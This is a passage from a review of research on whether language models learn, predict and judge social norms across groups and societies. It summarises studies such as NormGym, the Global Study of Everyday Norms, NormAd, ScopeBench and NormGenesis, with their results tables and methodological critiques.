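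Other evidence makes the contrast less clear. Zhao (2023) found that children with a stated goal, such as building a tower, kept to the demonstrated actions even though they lost a significant part of their reward by doing so. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that adults as well as children copied useless steps, apparently indiscriminately, when they didn't know they were in an experiment. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* points out that experiments on overimitation differ greatly in tasks and scoring, which makes their conclusions hard to combine.

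Unlike the debate, the puppet experiment shows what children think of somebody else's omission. An equivalent test for a model would be to show it a second newcomer who leaves out the star and ask whether that newcomer did anything wrong. A model that objected would have mistaken a habit for a norm, but one that didn't object might have copied the star only as a precaution.

### People and models learning the same rules

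*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did include people, but it tests movement rather than conversation. A newcomer walks around a simplified café or shop where the others follow an arbitrary rule, such as leaving only by the left door. A red X briefly marks anyone who breaks the rule. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of the tests in a familiar layout, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. The human figure was 88.0%, but this exaggerates the gap because the researchers counted only the best human performance on each rule. Fifty people each learned two of the 25 rules, so about four people attempted each one. The researchers wanted to show that people could solve the tasks, not to measure how well the average person did.

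Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule raised its success rate to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. The models learned most from sanctions they received, less from sanctions others received, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but dropped the belief only after receiving a red X itself.

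People mostly reported learning by watching others, or from both others' experience and their own. A newcomer who learns mainly by being sanctioned, as the models did, has to offend the group first. SCENE's correlations suggest that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro learned something from examples in a chat, so the problem may be milder with messages than with movements on a grid.

NormGym also gives a more favourable picture of copying. It retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rules the model had followed perfectly, this time giving all the other participants an additional habit that nobody enforced. The model still had a perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the rule. It is a stronger model than those in the debate and had already mastered these rules, so the result shows that a model can ignore an irrelevant habit, but not that models usually do.

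### From fitting in to judging

All of these tests measure how a model behaves in a group, which is only indirect evidence of how it judges others. *Behavior is Not Enough (2026)* argues that research on norms among language models must also make the models' expectations observable. A model that jokes about Leah's exam may expect the group to disapprove of sympathy, or it may be copying the last few messages. A model that comforts her may understand the norm but think that comforting her matters more. To test a model's judgment directly, researchers could ask it how the group would rate Omar's message and compare its answer with the group's actual rating.

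A model can also match a real group's style but get its mood wrong. In the preliminary study *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had models imitate Reddit users based on their past comments. The models reproduced the structure and formality of the comments well, but expressed too little joy and too much anger.

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested judgment more directly by having models predict which comments Reddit communities valued. The study used 75,000 comments from 15 communities and counted the top 5% by votes in each community as valued. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a valued comment above a less popular one, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.58 from the comment alone and 0.62 when also given a description of the community and the comment being answered.

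With a basic prompt, the models rejected over 80% of the valued comments, often missing inside references and casual humour. The wording of the question probably made this worse. The models had to say whether a comment was in the top 5%, but half the comments in the test were, so a model that took the 5% literally would nearly always answer no. Votes are also an imperfect measure of approval, and the comments date from 2016 and 2017.

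Training on a community's own comments helped more than better prompts did. Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller model than GPT-4o, scored 0.71 after this training when it had the same context. A large Reddit community can supply thousands of comments with votes, but Leah's friends have only their chat history, and they are unlikely to have recorded what they thought of each message.

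## How norms differ between societies

Models that predict Americans' average ratings very well capture surprisingly little of how norms differ between societies. This is surprising because people write constantly about how others behave in Japan, Brazil or Nigeria, so a model could learn a country's norms from its training text.

### A survey of everyday norms in 90 societies

In 2023 and 2024, the Global Study of Everyday Norms by Eriksson and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about the same 150 scenarios. The scenarios combined 15 behaviours, including talking, arguing, swearing, flirting and using a mobile phone, with 10 situations, such as a party or a funeral. Each participant rated a random selection of scenarios on a six-step scale, which the researchers coded from -2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each society's average for a scenario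 is based on about 54 ratings.

Norms varied far more between situations than between societies. The survey also measured individualistic morality, which is how far people put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity when these conflict. For example, one question asked what is right when someone must either cause a person pain or be disloyal to their own kin. Scores ranged from -1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. More individualistic societies tended to be more permissive, and the scores explained 57% of the variation in overall permissiveness between societies.

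The size of this difference depends on what people find wrong with a behaviour. Participants said whether someone who disapproved would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Societies agreed closely, for example that kissing in a job interview is vulgar, laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies lacks sense. But they weighted these problems differently. Individualistic societies were especially permissive about vulgar behaviour and less so about inconsiderate behaviour. Norms in Sweden and Ethiopia should therefore differ more for swearing than for loud laughter.

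*Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a theory with three factors: how much concern a behaviour raises, what type of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that type. The theory predicts 88% of the variance in the 150 norms across the 90 societies. Much of this probably comes from differences between scenarios that all societies share, since these are larger than the differences between societies. Even so, the differences between societies seem orderly enough for a model to learn.

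### Yes-or-no questions about etiquette

Earlier tests asked models for a verdict instead of a rating. For *NormAd* (2024), Rao, Yerukola and colleagues created 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. They took the norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and had GPT-4 turn them into stories. In one, Michael empties his plate at a friend's house to show how much he enjoyed the meal. According to the Atlas, this is wrong in Egypt, where leaving a little food shows appreciation and signals abundance.

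Models read stories and judged whether the behaviour in them was acceptable, unacceptable or neither. They were also given one of three things: the specific rule, the country and a general value such as "appreciation for the host's effort", or only the country. With the rule, GPT-4 was right 88% of the time and people 96%. With the value and country, the best models scored 59% to 63%. People from the country scored 92%, but they were tested on only 36 stories, about India, China and South Korea. With the country alone, the best models scored 51% to 56%. The larger models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from African and Islamic ones.

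The design of the test partly explains why models score low when they are given only the country. The expected answer is "neutral" when the behaviour in a story has nothing to do with the rule being tested. For example, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house in Mexico and offers some of the meal to another friend who turns up unexpectedly, while the rule is that it is fine to compliment the food. A model given the story and the country without the rule would reasonably answer that sharing lunch is acceptable.

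Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, repeated the test with seven models. On average, the models identified 47% of the neutral stories when given the rule but only 5% when given just a country. The researchers then left out the neutral stories and asked for yes-or-no answers. Each model's score was the share of acceptable acts it approved of minus the share of unacceptable acts it approved of, so guessing would score 0 and perfect answers 1. Given only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.88 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.57.

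Some recent models therefore seem to have learned a lot about national etiquette. However, *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on the yes-or-no stories fell from 59% to 54% when the prompt named the country. Most of the small models that Singh and colleagues tested did better than that, so different prompts may partly explain this result.

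A yes-or-no answer also can't show how much two societies differ. If people in one country mildly disapprove of a remark and people in another find it outrageous, the right answer is "no" for both. And because the Atlas is a guide for outsiders, *NormAd* tests differences that someone has already written down, which are the most likely to appear in a model's training data.

### Getting the pattern right and the size wrong

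Ratings can show separately whether a model identifies which societies are stricter and whether it correctly estimates how much stricter they are. The correlation between the model's estimates and people's average ratings across societies measures the first, and compression measures the second. For a given scenario, compression is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of people's average ratings. A value below 1 means that the model understates the differences between societies.

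The table shows ratings of singing on a bus in three invented societies.

| | People | Model with the right pattern | Model with the right size | Model with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | -1.0 | -0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Midland | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | -0.5 |
| Southland | 1.0 | 0.4 | -1.0 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Compression | | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | -0.50 | 0.33 |

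The first model ranks the societies correctly but shows only 40% of the real differences, so multiplying its estimates by 2.5 would give people's ratings exactly. The second model's estimates are as spread out as people's ratings, but it rates the most permissive society as the strictest, which multiplying can't correct. The third model has both problems, and its figures are close to those of real models.

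### How four models did

In 2026, Eriksson and colleagues used the survey to test GPT-5. Based on the results, they registered two predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method was much the same as in the earlier test on American norms, except that each prompt named one of the 90 societies.

| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Average rating compared with people's | Mean absolute error |
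|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.32 too low | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.64 too low | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.19 too low | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.44 too low | 0.85 |

All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, on average, and their estimates only weakly indicated which societies were stricter. Overall, the models were also stricter than people.

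Noise in the survey explains a little of this. Because each average comes from a limited number of ratings, even a model that gave every society's true average would correlate with the survey at only about 0.90. Correcting for this and for inconsistency in the models' answers raises their correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. With a similar correction, compression is between 0.47 and 0.54.

The same models did much better at ranking the 150 scenarios within a society, where their correlations with people's ratings averaged 0.83 to 0.87. This task is easier because most norms are shared across societies. A model could use worldwide averages alone to predict correctly that Nigerians prefer talking at a party to shouting at a funeral. A high correlation for Nigeria therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything specific to Nigeria.

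### Better on kissing than on talking

The models distinguished societies much better for some behaviours than for others. The table shows GPT-5's results for seven of the behaviours, averaged over the ten situations. The last column gives the share who chose "vulgar" among participants who named vulgarity, inconsiderateness or lack of sense as the main problem.

| Behaviour | Correlation across societies | Share choosing "vulgar" |
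|---|---|---|
| Kissing | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirting | 0.58 | 46% |
| Swearing | 0.42 | 46% |
| Laughing out loud | 0.28 | 16% |
| Arguing | 0.16 | 15% |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 | 8% |
| Talking | 0.07 | 13% |

The other three models ranked the behaviours in a similar order. The more vulgar people found a scenario, the better the models identified which societies accepted it, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed. The researchers had predicted this for the three newer models. They suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour, so the training text contains more about these differences. They call this explanation provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

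The models may also be relying on rough information about which societies are religious. In the survey, societies with a more individualistic morality were more tolerant of vulgar behaviour and less religious. Ranking societies by religious belief alone could therefore predict their views on public kissing fairly well, but would be much less useful for predicting their views on talking on a bus. Comparing the models' estimates with this ranking would show how much they capture beyond differences in religious belief.

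The results at the bottom of the table are the most worrying for advice about conversation. Someone preparing to work abroad might ask whether colleagues chat on the bus or look at their phones in a restaurant. GPT-5 was barely able to identify which societies were more accepting of behavior like this.

### Why norms in richer countries look easier to predict

The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues first removed the average difference between a model's judgments and people's in each society, so that a model wouldn't lose accuracy just for being too strict overall. They then correlated the remaining error with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure based on income, education and life expectancy. Across 85 societies, the correlation ranged from -0.52 for GPT-5.4 to -0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

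Models may predict ratings from rich countries better because they were trained on more text about those countries. People's ratings there are also easier to predict. They are closer to the worldwide pattern, so a model can do well by reproducing only that pattern. They also vary more across scenarios, which suits models that exaggerate the difference between good and bad behaviour.

Suppose a model rates eating in a restaurant at 2 and shouting at a funeral at -2 for every society. If people in one society rate them at 1.5 and -1.5, the model's error there is 0.5. If people in another rate them at 0.8 and -0.8, its error is 1.2. The error is more than twice as large for the second society, even though the model has learned the same amount about both.

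When the researchers took both features into account, the link with development mostly disappeared. On a scale where -1 is a perfect negative relationship, it shrank from -0.75 to -0.14 for GPT-5 and from -0.77 to -0.17 for Gemini. For the other two models it was no longer statistically detectable. Development may still matter, because developed societies also tend to have more spread-out ratings (a correlation of 0.71), which makes the two hard to separate.

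The narrower spread in some societies may reflect careless answers rather than culture. Careless answers pull the averages towards the middle of the scale, and the share of participants who passed the survey's attention check varied widely between societies. Lower-quality data could therefore explain some of the models' apparent errors about poorer countries.

Another analysis is also evidence against a simple Western advantage. The researchers measured how much of each society's departure from the worldwide averages a model reproduced. GPT-5 reproduced 38% in the average Asian society and 25% in the average Western or African one. The other three models also did best in Asia. They were better at ranking scenarios within Western societies, but no better at reproducing how those societies differed from the worldwide averages.

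### Asking in the local language

The survey used 41 translated questionnaires, but the main test of the models was in English. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test in the local language, using 30 scenarios for 16 societies.

| Model | Compression, English | Compression, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
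| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Using local languages helped a little. Claude's estimates became twice as spread out, but their correlation with people's ratings hardly rose. This reduction in compression is partly misleading, because using a different language for each society can itself create differences if a model tends to give lower numbers in one language than in another.

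The researchers checked this by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. When Claude answered about all four countries in Turkish, its compression was 0.74, compared with 0.41 in English, but its estimates followed the real differences less closely. Asking about each country in its own language brought the estimates closer to the real differences for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but not for GPT-5 or Claude.

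Algeria and Saudi Arabia offer a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The researchers calculated how much each model's estimates for the two countries differed for every one-point difference between Algerians' and Saudis' ratings. A model that fully reproduced the differences would score 1. The four models scored between -0.02 and 0.10 in English and between -0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so none could distinguish the two societies. However, this is only one pair of countries, and the scenarios left out kissing, which the researchers could not ask about in Saudi Arabia and which the models usually judge most accurately.

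Research on broader values also suggests that the language of the prompt matters less than naming the country. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) asked ten models 63 questions from two values surveys, in 11 languages. Asking a model to answer from a country's perspective brought its answers closer to those of people there than asking in the local language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in English.

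### When the prompt names no country

Most people who ask whether a message sounds rude don't say where they live. To see what models assume in that case, Eriksson and colleagues had them rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society. They then compared each model's ratings with those it had given for the 90 named societies.

For three of the models, the closest match was their own estimates for the United States, at an average distance of 0.11 to 0.20 points. For Claude, it was Australia (0.16), followed by the United States (0.17). When the researchers ranked each model's estimates by how close they were to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st out of 90, so the match isn't due to the models treating it as a typical society.

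However, the models' default ratings were not especially close to those of real Americans, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies. A user in Lagos who doesn't mention Nigeria will therefore tend to get the model's inaccurate idea of American manners.

The default may differ for other subjects. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer questions about values as a "typical person", and their answers resembled those of Catholic Europe. Naming a country moved the answers towards that country's values, but not far enough. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found a bias towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

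### Were students a fair comparison?

On average across societies, 70% of the survey's participants were students, and the average age was 28. If students in Pakistan have different manners from other Pakistanis, a model could describe Pakistani manners correctly and still appear wrong when compared with the survey.

Eriksson and colleagues reply that their samples resembled nationally representative ones in other respects. Across 70 to 74 societies, average answers about personal freedoms, gender equality and belief in God correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those in representative surveys. They also compared the students' ratings with those of all participants in 54 societies and found them almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.98. When they asked GPT-5 to estimate what university students would say, its estimates correlated at 0.30 with the students' ratings, hardly better than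 the 0.28 it had achieved with the general prompt.

The figure of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because students made up most of the full samples and the two sets of averages had to be similar. The test with GPT-5 is more convincing. If the model had known a country's norms well and had only been describing the wrong people, it should have improved when told to describe students. The first argument is more reassuring about kissing, which people tend to link with religious and sexual values, than about talking on a bus.

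Unusual samples could also affect how much the models seem to compress differences between countries. The survey recruited participants through 125 sites, by email, social media and survey companies, and paid them in different ways. If one country's participants came mostly from a single liberal university and another's from a commercial panel, the two countries would look more different than they are, and the models would seem to understate the differences more than they do. Representative surveys of everyday norms would settle whether this happened.

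### Knowledge, prompting or calibration

Eriksson and colleagues give three possible reasons for the models' poor results. The models may not know much about each society's norms, the prompts may fail to bring out what they know, or the models may be bad at turning their knowledge into numbers. The researchers say their tests can't separate these explanations, but other evidence can narrow them down.

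Stretching the estimates would cure poor calibration, but only if the pattern is right. Suppose a model's average rating for a scenario is correct, its compression is k and its correlation with people across societies is r. As a share of the variance between societies, its average squared error is

1 + k² − 2kr

A model that rated every society the same would have a k of 0 and an error of 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average figures (k = 0.47, r = 0.33) give an error of 1 + 0.22 − 0.31 = 0.91, which is slightly better. Stretching its estimates to the full human spread would make k equal to 1 and raise the error to 1 + 1 − 0.66 = 1.34, which is worse than rating every society the same.

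The error is smallest when k equals r, so a model that predicts differences between societies poorly should give estimates that are less spread out than people's ratings. The four models don't compress too much by this standard, because their k values (0.43 to 0.49) are higher than their correlations (0.23 to 0.33). These figures are averages across scenarios, and for some behaviours the error might be smaller if the estimates were more spread out. Still, the main problem is that the models are poor at identifying which societies are stricter.

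Better prompts can help a model use cultural knowledge it already has. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models gave more locally appropriate answers when the prompt stated the cultural context. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models imitate participants in a survey of 30 European countries. Adding the country to a short description of each person raised the typical correlation between real and simulated country averages from -0.03 to 0.52. Adding more personal details did not consistently improve the results.

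Wang also found that the models ranked countries backwards on some questions because the prompt gave only the numbers on the answer scale. Describing the ends of the scale in words fixed this error, which could easily be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

The lack of these remedies can't explain much of the failure on everyday norms, because Eriksson and colleagues' prompts already named the society and described both ends of the scale. They also tried asking directly how appropriate a behaviour was, and using a scale from 0 to 100, but compression stayed between 0.41 and 0.55 and the correlations remained low.

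Models do much better on attitudes and values that surveys have measured for decades. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the averages that Claude produced for 27 European Union countries correlated with the real ones at up to 0.65. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, about religion, authority, tolerance and similar subjects in 40 countries. They mapped the answers on two dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. The models placed countries an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from their real positions, while the average country was 0.40 units from the centre of the map. Only three of the eight combinations of model and dimension showed compression.

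Models can therefore represent large differences between countries when they have enough information about the subject. Their training data may even include the results of the World Values Survey, which Daryani and colleagues used for comparison and which researchers have discussed for decades. Far less has been written about how Algerians and Saudis feel about talking on a bus, so the poor results on everyday norms are most likely due to a lack of information. However, Daryani and colleagues used newer models and asked what share of people would choose each answer, which may account for some of the difference. Asking the same models the same kind of question about everyday norms would test this.

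Local data may be more useful than a better prompt. In Wang's study, the average of neighbouring countries' survey results predicted a country's attitudes more accurately than the models did under any prompt, and ranked countries about as well. A company writing customer service messages for Algeria could learn more from a small survey there, or even from one in Tunisia, than from asking a model to imagine an Algerian.

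## Spotting violations in dialogues across cultures

A survey scenario such as "talk on a bus" states the behaviour to be judged, but in a conversation the model has to find it. Suppose Daniel moves from his company's Chicago office to its Shanghai office and ends a message to his new manager with "Thanks, Wei!" To spot the possible violation, a model has to identify the relevant norm (how to address a superior), decide whether the American or the Chinese version applies, and locate the words that break it.

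Pujari and Goldwasser (2024), in *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, also use forms of address as an example, noting that calling superiors by their first names is common in Western workplaces but rare in Asian ones. They had GPT-3.5 describe the norms and violations in about 23,000 Chinese conversations, many of them from television series. Three annotators from the culture then checked a sample. They found that 81% of the descriptions were relevant to the conversation, but that only 60% of the verdicts on whether someone had broken the norm were right. Random guessing would get 50%. After other models filtered out doubtful answers, the figures rose to 88% and 66%. GPT-3.5 is old, but the gap suggests that finding a norm is easier than deciding whether a particular remark breaks it.

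### Deciding whose norm applies

In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 models can identify whom a norm applies to. They labelled 3,323 norms as universal, such as the ban on torture, or culture-specific, such as the Chinese rule against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When models had to label each norm as universal or specific, GPT-4.1 called 70% of the universal norms specific, while six Llama and Mistral models were right at least 97% of the time. When the researchers asked about one country at a time, some of those six linked about a third of the specific norms to at least one wrong country. A few of these mistakes may be defensible. Leaving chopsticks upright is bad manners in Japan too, so a model that says so would lose credit if the answer key lists only China.

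Liang and colleagues also showed the models statements that misrepresented whom a norm applies to, and asked whether the statements were accurate. Apart from one model that mostly refused to answer, the models accepted the error or added a new one in 29% to 51% of cases. How well a model had labelled the norms was almost unrelated to how well it did on this task (a correlation of 0.09).

The models did worst on universal norms presented as local ones, with failure rates of 44% to 87%. Counting some of these as failures may be harsh, since it can be accurate to say that a country forbids torture even though other countries do too. The mistake that would matter most to Daniel is presenting a local custom as a rule for everyone. The models did much better here, failing to reject it in only 2% to 17% of cases.

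### Eight exchanges in 512 versions

*Strangers in a new culture see only what they know* (Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on short exchanges between people from different countries. It used two of the dimensions by which the psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures: power distance (how far people accept an unequal distribution of power) and uncertainty avoidance (how strongly they prefer rules and stability to ambiguity).

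The researchers wrote four exchanges with a violation and four similar ones without. They varied the age group, gender and nationality of the sender and the receiver, which produced 64 versions of each exchange and 512 in total. They asked GPT-4o for a one-word answer on whether a cross-cultural violation had occurred. It flagged 92 of the 256 intended violations (36%) and only one of the 256 harmless exchanges.

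| Dimension | Intended violation | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance | The sender suggests entering a competition, and the receiver objects that the guidelines are unclear and they could look unprofessional | 4 of 64 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | The sender is afraid to pitch an idea, and the receiver tells them not to worry so much | 2 of 64 |
| Power distance | The sender suspects a mistake in a contract, and the receiver refuses to question the human resources supervisor | 38 of 64 |
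| Power distance | The sender asks for help with a presentation, and the receiver says it isn't necessary | 48 of 64 |

GPT-4o found 67% of the intended violations about power distance but only 5% of those about uncertainty avoidance. Not all models flag so few exchanges. In a pilot with 28 exchanges, GPT-3.5 detected 93% of the misunderstandings but recognised only 57% of the harmless exchanges as harmless.

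The ages of the two people made a difference, although Weng and colleagues included age as a distraction that should not affect the answer.

| Sender's age | Receiver's age | Intended violations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 40–59 | 40–59 | 30 of 64 (47%) |
| 40–59 | 18–25 | 25 of 64 (39%) |
| 18–25 | 18–25 | 21 of 64 (33%) |
| 18–25 | 40–59 | 16 of 64 (25%) |

Age could be relevant, because many people think it ruder to brush off an older colleague than a younger one. In all four exchanges the receiver's reply causes the problem, so a model that judged the same way would flag the most violations when a young receiver answers an older sender. GPT-4o flagged more when both speakers were older, which deference to age doesn't explain. Gender also mattered, with the model flagging 47% of the intended violations between two men, 34% between two women and 31% between a man and a woman.

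GPT-4o flagged none of the exchanges between Indians and Mexicans. The study's design could explain this more simply than Weng and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4o may have learned less about people from these countries. Both countries rank high on power distance, so the pair appeared only in the exchanges about uncertainty avoidance, where GPT-4o flagged just 6 of 128 intended violations. Of those 128, 32 involved an Indian and a Mexican. If the six flags had been spread at random, there would still be a 17% chance that none fell on this pair.

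### Would people call these violations?

In the exchange about pitching an idea, the receiver replies, "We're just in the early stages. You shouldn't be so worried about it." In the harmless version, the reply is "I think it's okay to share your idea even if it's not perfect yet." The first reply is a little more dismissive, but many people would take both as encouragement. If most people would read them that way, GPT-4o was right to flag only two of the 64 versions, and its 5% score means it disagreed with the researchers rather than with the public.

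Weng and colleagues based the labels on Hofstede's theory and on interviews with people who had recently lived abroad. Several researchers reviewed the exchanges, but the team left human evaluation to future work. The web page of the cross cultural communications project at Brigham Young University, where some of the team work, lists the interviews and the GPT-4o study as its publications, but no study in which people rate the exchanges. The labels also depend on the assumption that each person has the typical attitudes of their country. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that Hofstede advised against applying his dimensions to individuals.

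GPT-4o seems to have reacted to the unhelpful reply itself rather than to cultural differences. In a further check, the researchers ran the exchange about the contract 20 times without stating anyone's nationality, age or gender, and GPT-4o reported a cross-cultural violation 19 times. With those details, it reported one in only 38 of 64 versions (59%). Its one-word answers don't show which norm it judged to be broken, or by whom.

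People from the same country don't always agree about violations either. *VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 15-second clips from American series such as *Friends* and *Suits* and from comparable Chinese series. Gemini 2.0 suggested a norm for each clip and whether someone kept or broke it, and three annotators from the relevant country corrected the suggestions. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 for the American series and from 0.27 to 0.45 for the Chinese series.

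Agreement may be lower for the Chinese clips because Gemini's suggestions for them were worse, not because Chinese norms are less clear. Annotators changed 42% to 53% of the entries for the Chinese clips, compared with 18% to 26% for the American clips, which gave them more chances to differ. In both countries, they agreed most about a drama set in a law firm.

Varimalla and colleagues then tested seven small open models on the corrected clips. They concluded that the models were worse on Chinese culture and mostly worse at detecting violations than at recognising when someone kept a norm. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the violations and is usually right when it reports one. The best score for violations was 65 out of 100 on the American clips and 49 on the Chinese clips.

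However, violations made up 39% of the American cases but only 20% of the Chinese ones, and rare events are harder to score well on. Guessing by coin toss would score about 44 on American violations and 29 on Chinese ones, so the best models beat chance by about 20 points on both. One model scored 89 for recognising kept norms in the Chinese clips and 7 for violations, which is close to what a program would score by answering "kept" every time.

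### Repairing a breach

Daniel can still recover by apologising to Wei and asking how he would like to be addressed. *RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) included such repairs in an early test based on Chinese norms. A model had to detect the violation, estimate how serious its effects would be, suggest a better message and explain why it was better. People wrote 512 of the dataset's 9,258 dialogues, and ChatGPT wrote the rest.

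ChatGPT did poorly at the first step, identifying which type of norm a message involved, such as one about requests or apologies. Its F1 score was 46, while a much smaller model trained on the dialogues scored 61. It was much better at repairs. For 100 messages that broke a norm, annotators judged that its suggestions fixed the problem in 87% of cases, compared with 96% for suggestions written by people. But those messages had already been identified as violations. Someone like Daniel, who doesn't know that he has done anything wrong, needs the model to detect the violation first.

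For *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 10,800 dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean. In a third of them the speakers keep a norm, in a third someone breaks one, and in a third someone breaks one and then repairs the damage. More than 85% of the repairs took several steps. The most common sequence differed between languages:

- English: explanation, apology, compensation (33% of the repaired dialogues)
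- Chinese: apology, explanation, compensation (29%)
- Korean: empathy, apology, explanation (32%)

Hong and colleagues argue that these sequences reflect real cultural differences. Native speakers or cultural experts checked the norms behind the dialogues, but GPT-4.1 generated the speakers' attempts to make amends. The sequences therefore show how GPT-4.1 portrays Korean apologies. Testing whether that portrayal is accurate would require recordings of real apologies. Even within each language, about two-thirds of the repaired dialogues followed some other sequence.

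In the same study, GPT-4o and native speakers both used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how well the dialogues fitted social norms.

| Dialogue | Korean: GPT-4o | Korean: people | Chinese: GPT-4o | Chinese: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm kept | 4.71 | 4.50 | 4.98 | 4.75 |
| Norm broken, then repaired | 3.82 | 4.38 | 3.53 | 4.50 |
| Norm broken | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

People rated the repaired dialogues nearly as highly as those with no violation, while GPT-4o rated the repaired ones about 0.9 points lower for Korean and 1.5 points lower for Chinese. GPT-4o may give less weight to an apology than people do, much as other models kept treating a remark as meant after the speaker had taken it back. Or it may have applied the criterion more literally, since a repaired dialogue still contains a violation. The human evidence is thin, because only four Korean and two Chinese students took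 part, and every human average is a multiple of 0.125, which suggests that each is based on very few ratings.

Training on the dialogues did seem to help. Hong and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o mini on a selection of them that included repairs and another on an older dataset, NormDial. They gave both copies 100 conversations in which someone had broken a norm, and people preferred the first copy's continuations in 82% of comparisons. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so the repairs may not be the reason. Training a copy on the new dialogues without the repairs would show whether the repairs made the difference.

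### Norms for the model's own replies

*Cultural Compass*, by Cheng and colleagues, distinguishes norms between people from norms between a person and an AI. If Daniel asks a chatbot how to greet Wei and it gives him bad advice, it has made a mistake about the first kind of norm. If the advice is good but Daniel finds the chatbot's tone rude, the problem concerns the second kind.

They demonstrated a method for detecting violations of both, using the etiquette norms from *NormAd*. It has four steps:

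1. Write 40 prompts for each norm. They cover four types of request, such as asking for a recommendation or an explanation, and five ways of involving the norm, each with and without the name of the country. In some prompts the user challenges the norm, and in others the norm is irrelevant.
2. Collect a model's reply to each prompt.
3. Have an LLM judge pick out the norms that are relevant to the prompt, with separate searches for the two kinds.
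4. Have a second LLM judge decide whether the reply violates any of those norms.

For norms between people, the second judge looks for replies that encourage or justify a breach by the user. For example, a reply that tells a guest in Egypt to finish all the food would violate the norm of leaving a little. For norms between a person and an AI, the judge considers only how the model treats the user.

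Separating the two judgments makes it easier to see why a reply failed, but errors can build up. Suppose the first judge finds 80% of the relevant norms and the second recognises 80% of the violations of those norms. Together they would detect only 64% of the violations. The first judge can also pick an irrelevant norm, which can lead the second to report a violation where there is none.

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on three models in May and June 2025. The table gives the share of replies with a violation.

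| Model | Between people, no country named | Between people, country named | Person and AI, no country named | Person and AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

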